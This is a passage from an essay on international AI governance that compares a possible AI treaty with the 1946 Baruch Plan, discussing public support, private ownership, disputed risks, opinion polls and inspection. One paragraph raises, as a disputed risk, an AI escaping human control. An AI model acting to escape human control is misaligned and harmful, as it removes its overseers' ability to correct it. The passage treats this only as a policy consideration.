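*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It suggests that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor and control. The largest AI models now need huge numbers of chips, so they largely meet the last two conditions, although better training methods may change that. Whether they meet the first is much more controversial.

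**A shared war and a visible catastrophe.** The negotiators of 1946 had just been allies in a world war, and everyone had heard what happened to Hiroshima. AI has had no comparable event, which makes it harder to win public support for controlling it. But Hiroshima also led Stalin to begin a crash programme to build a bomb, and a dramatic demonstration of AI's power could likewise make governments want it more. Bohr had a similar reason for wanting talks before the bomb existed, and in this respect an agreement on AI might be easier to reach early. An accident might have a different effect from a successful weapon, because it would not show rivals anything they wanted to copy.

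Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that two other changes since 1946 favoured international control. The great powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and the powers knew more about each other. This knowledge is still an advantage, since foreigners can use Chinese models and read Chinese research. The point about interests is less convincing now that the United States restricts China's supply of chips to keep its lead.

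Governments cannot simply hand over technology that companies own, and the companies would stand to lose a lot of money. Chesterman adds that organisations such as the UN are badly suited to dealing with private firms and often strongly oppose letting them take part directly. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, passed in 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

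Private ownership makes an agreement harder to reach, but it should make inspection easier. Companies sell their models to the public, publish some of their research and already answer to courts and regulators. Their staff also move between firms, so secrets are harder to keep than they were at Los Alamos or in Stalin's closed cities. This advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced work for military purposes.

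**Disputed risks.** Several of the writers Hatz reviewed point out that there is no consensus on the dangers of AI like the one on the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. This makes control harder, since a government that does not believe in a danger will not give up much to avoid it. But even in 1946, people who agreed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city did not agree that an arms race would be a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe found that Stalin and many American officials were not very worried about one.

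Opinion polls can make agreement look closer than it is. In October 1945, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent supported international control through the UN Security Council. Guerreschi reports that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international treaty on AI. If 1945 is any guide, many of them would object once they learned what the United States would have to give up.

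Governments would find it easier to cooperate if they came to believe in one of the disputed risks, that an AI could escape human control. An atomic bomb was dangerous mainly to the other side, so each country could hope to be safer by having more of them. An AI that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. If the United States and China both believed this, each would have a reason to stop that did not depend on trusting the other, because cheating would probably mean losing control of its own system. The dispute matters because a government that thought it could control its system would still be tempted to cheat.

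Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power, whereas extra warheads eventually stopped doing so. This makes a permanent limit on AI harder to keep, because a country would always gain something by exceeding it.

Small violations could be less dangerous under an AI treaty than under the Baruch Plan. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. They argue that the value of AI, by contrast, rises continuously. In the disarmed world that the American consultants imagined, one hidden bomb could have been decisive, so inspection had to be almost perfect. If a slightly better AI model gives only a slight advantage, a treaty could survive some cheating, and inspectors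 would mainly need to catch large violations. But if AI sped up AI research so much that a small secret lead quickly became a large one, inspectors would have to catch cheating early, and inspection would have to be nearly as strict as in the 1946 plan.
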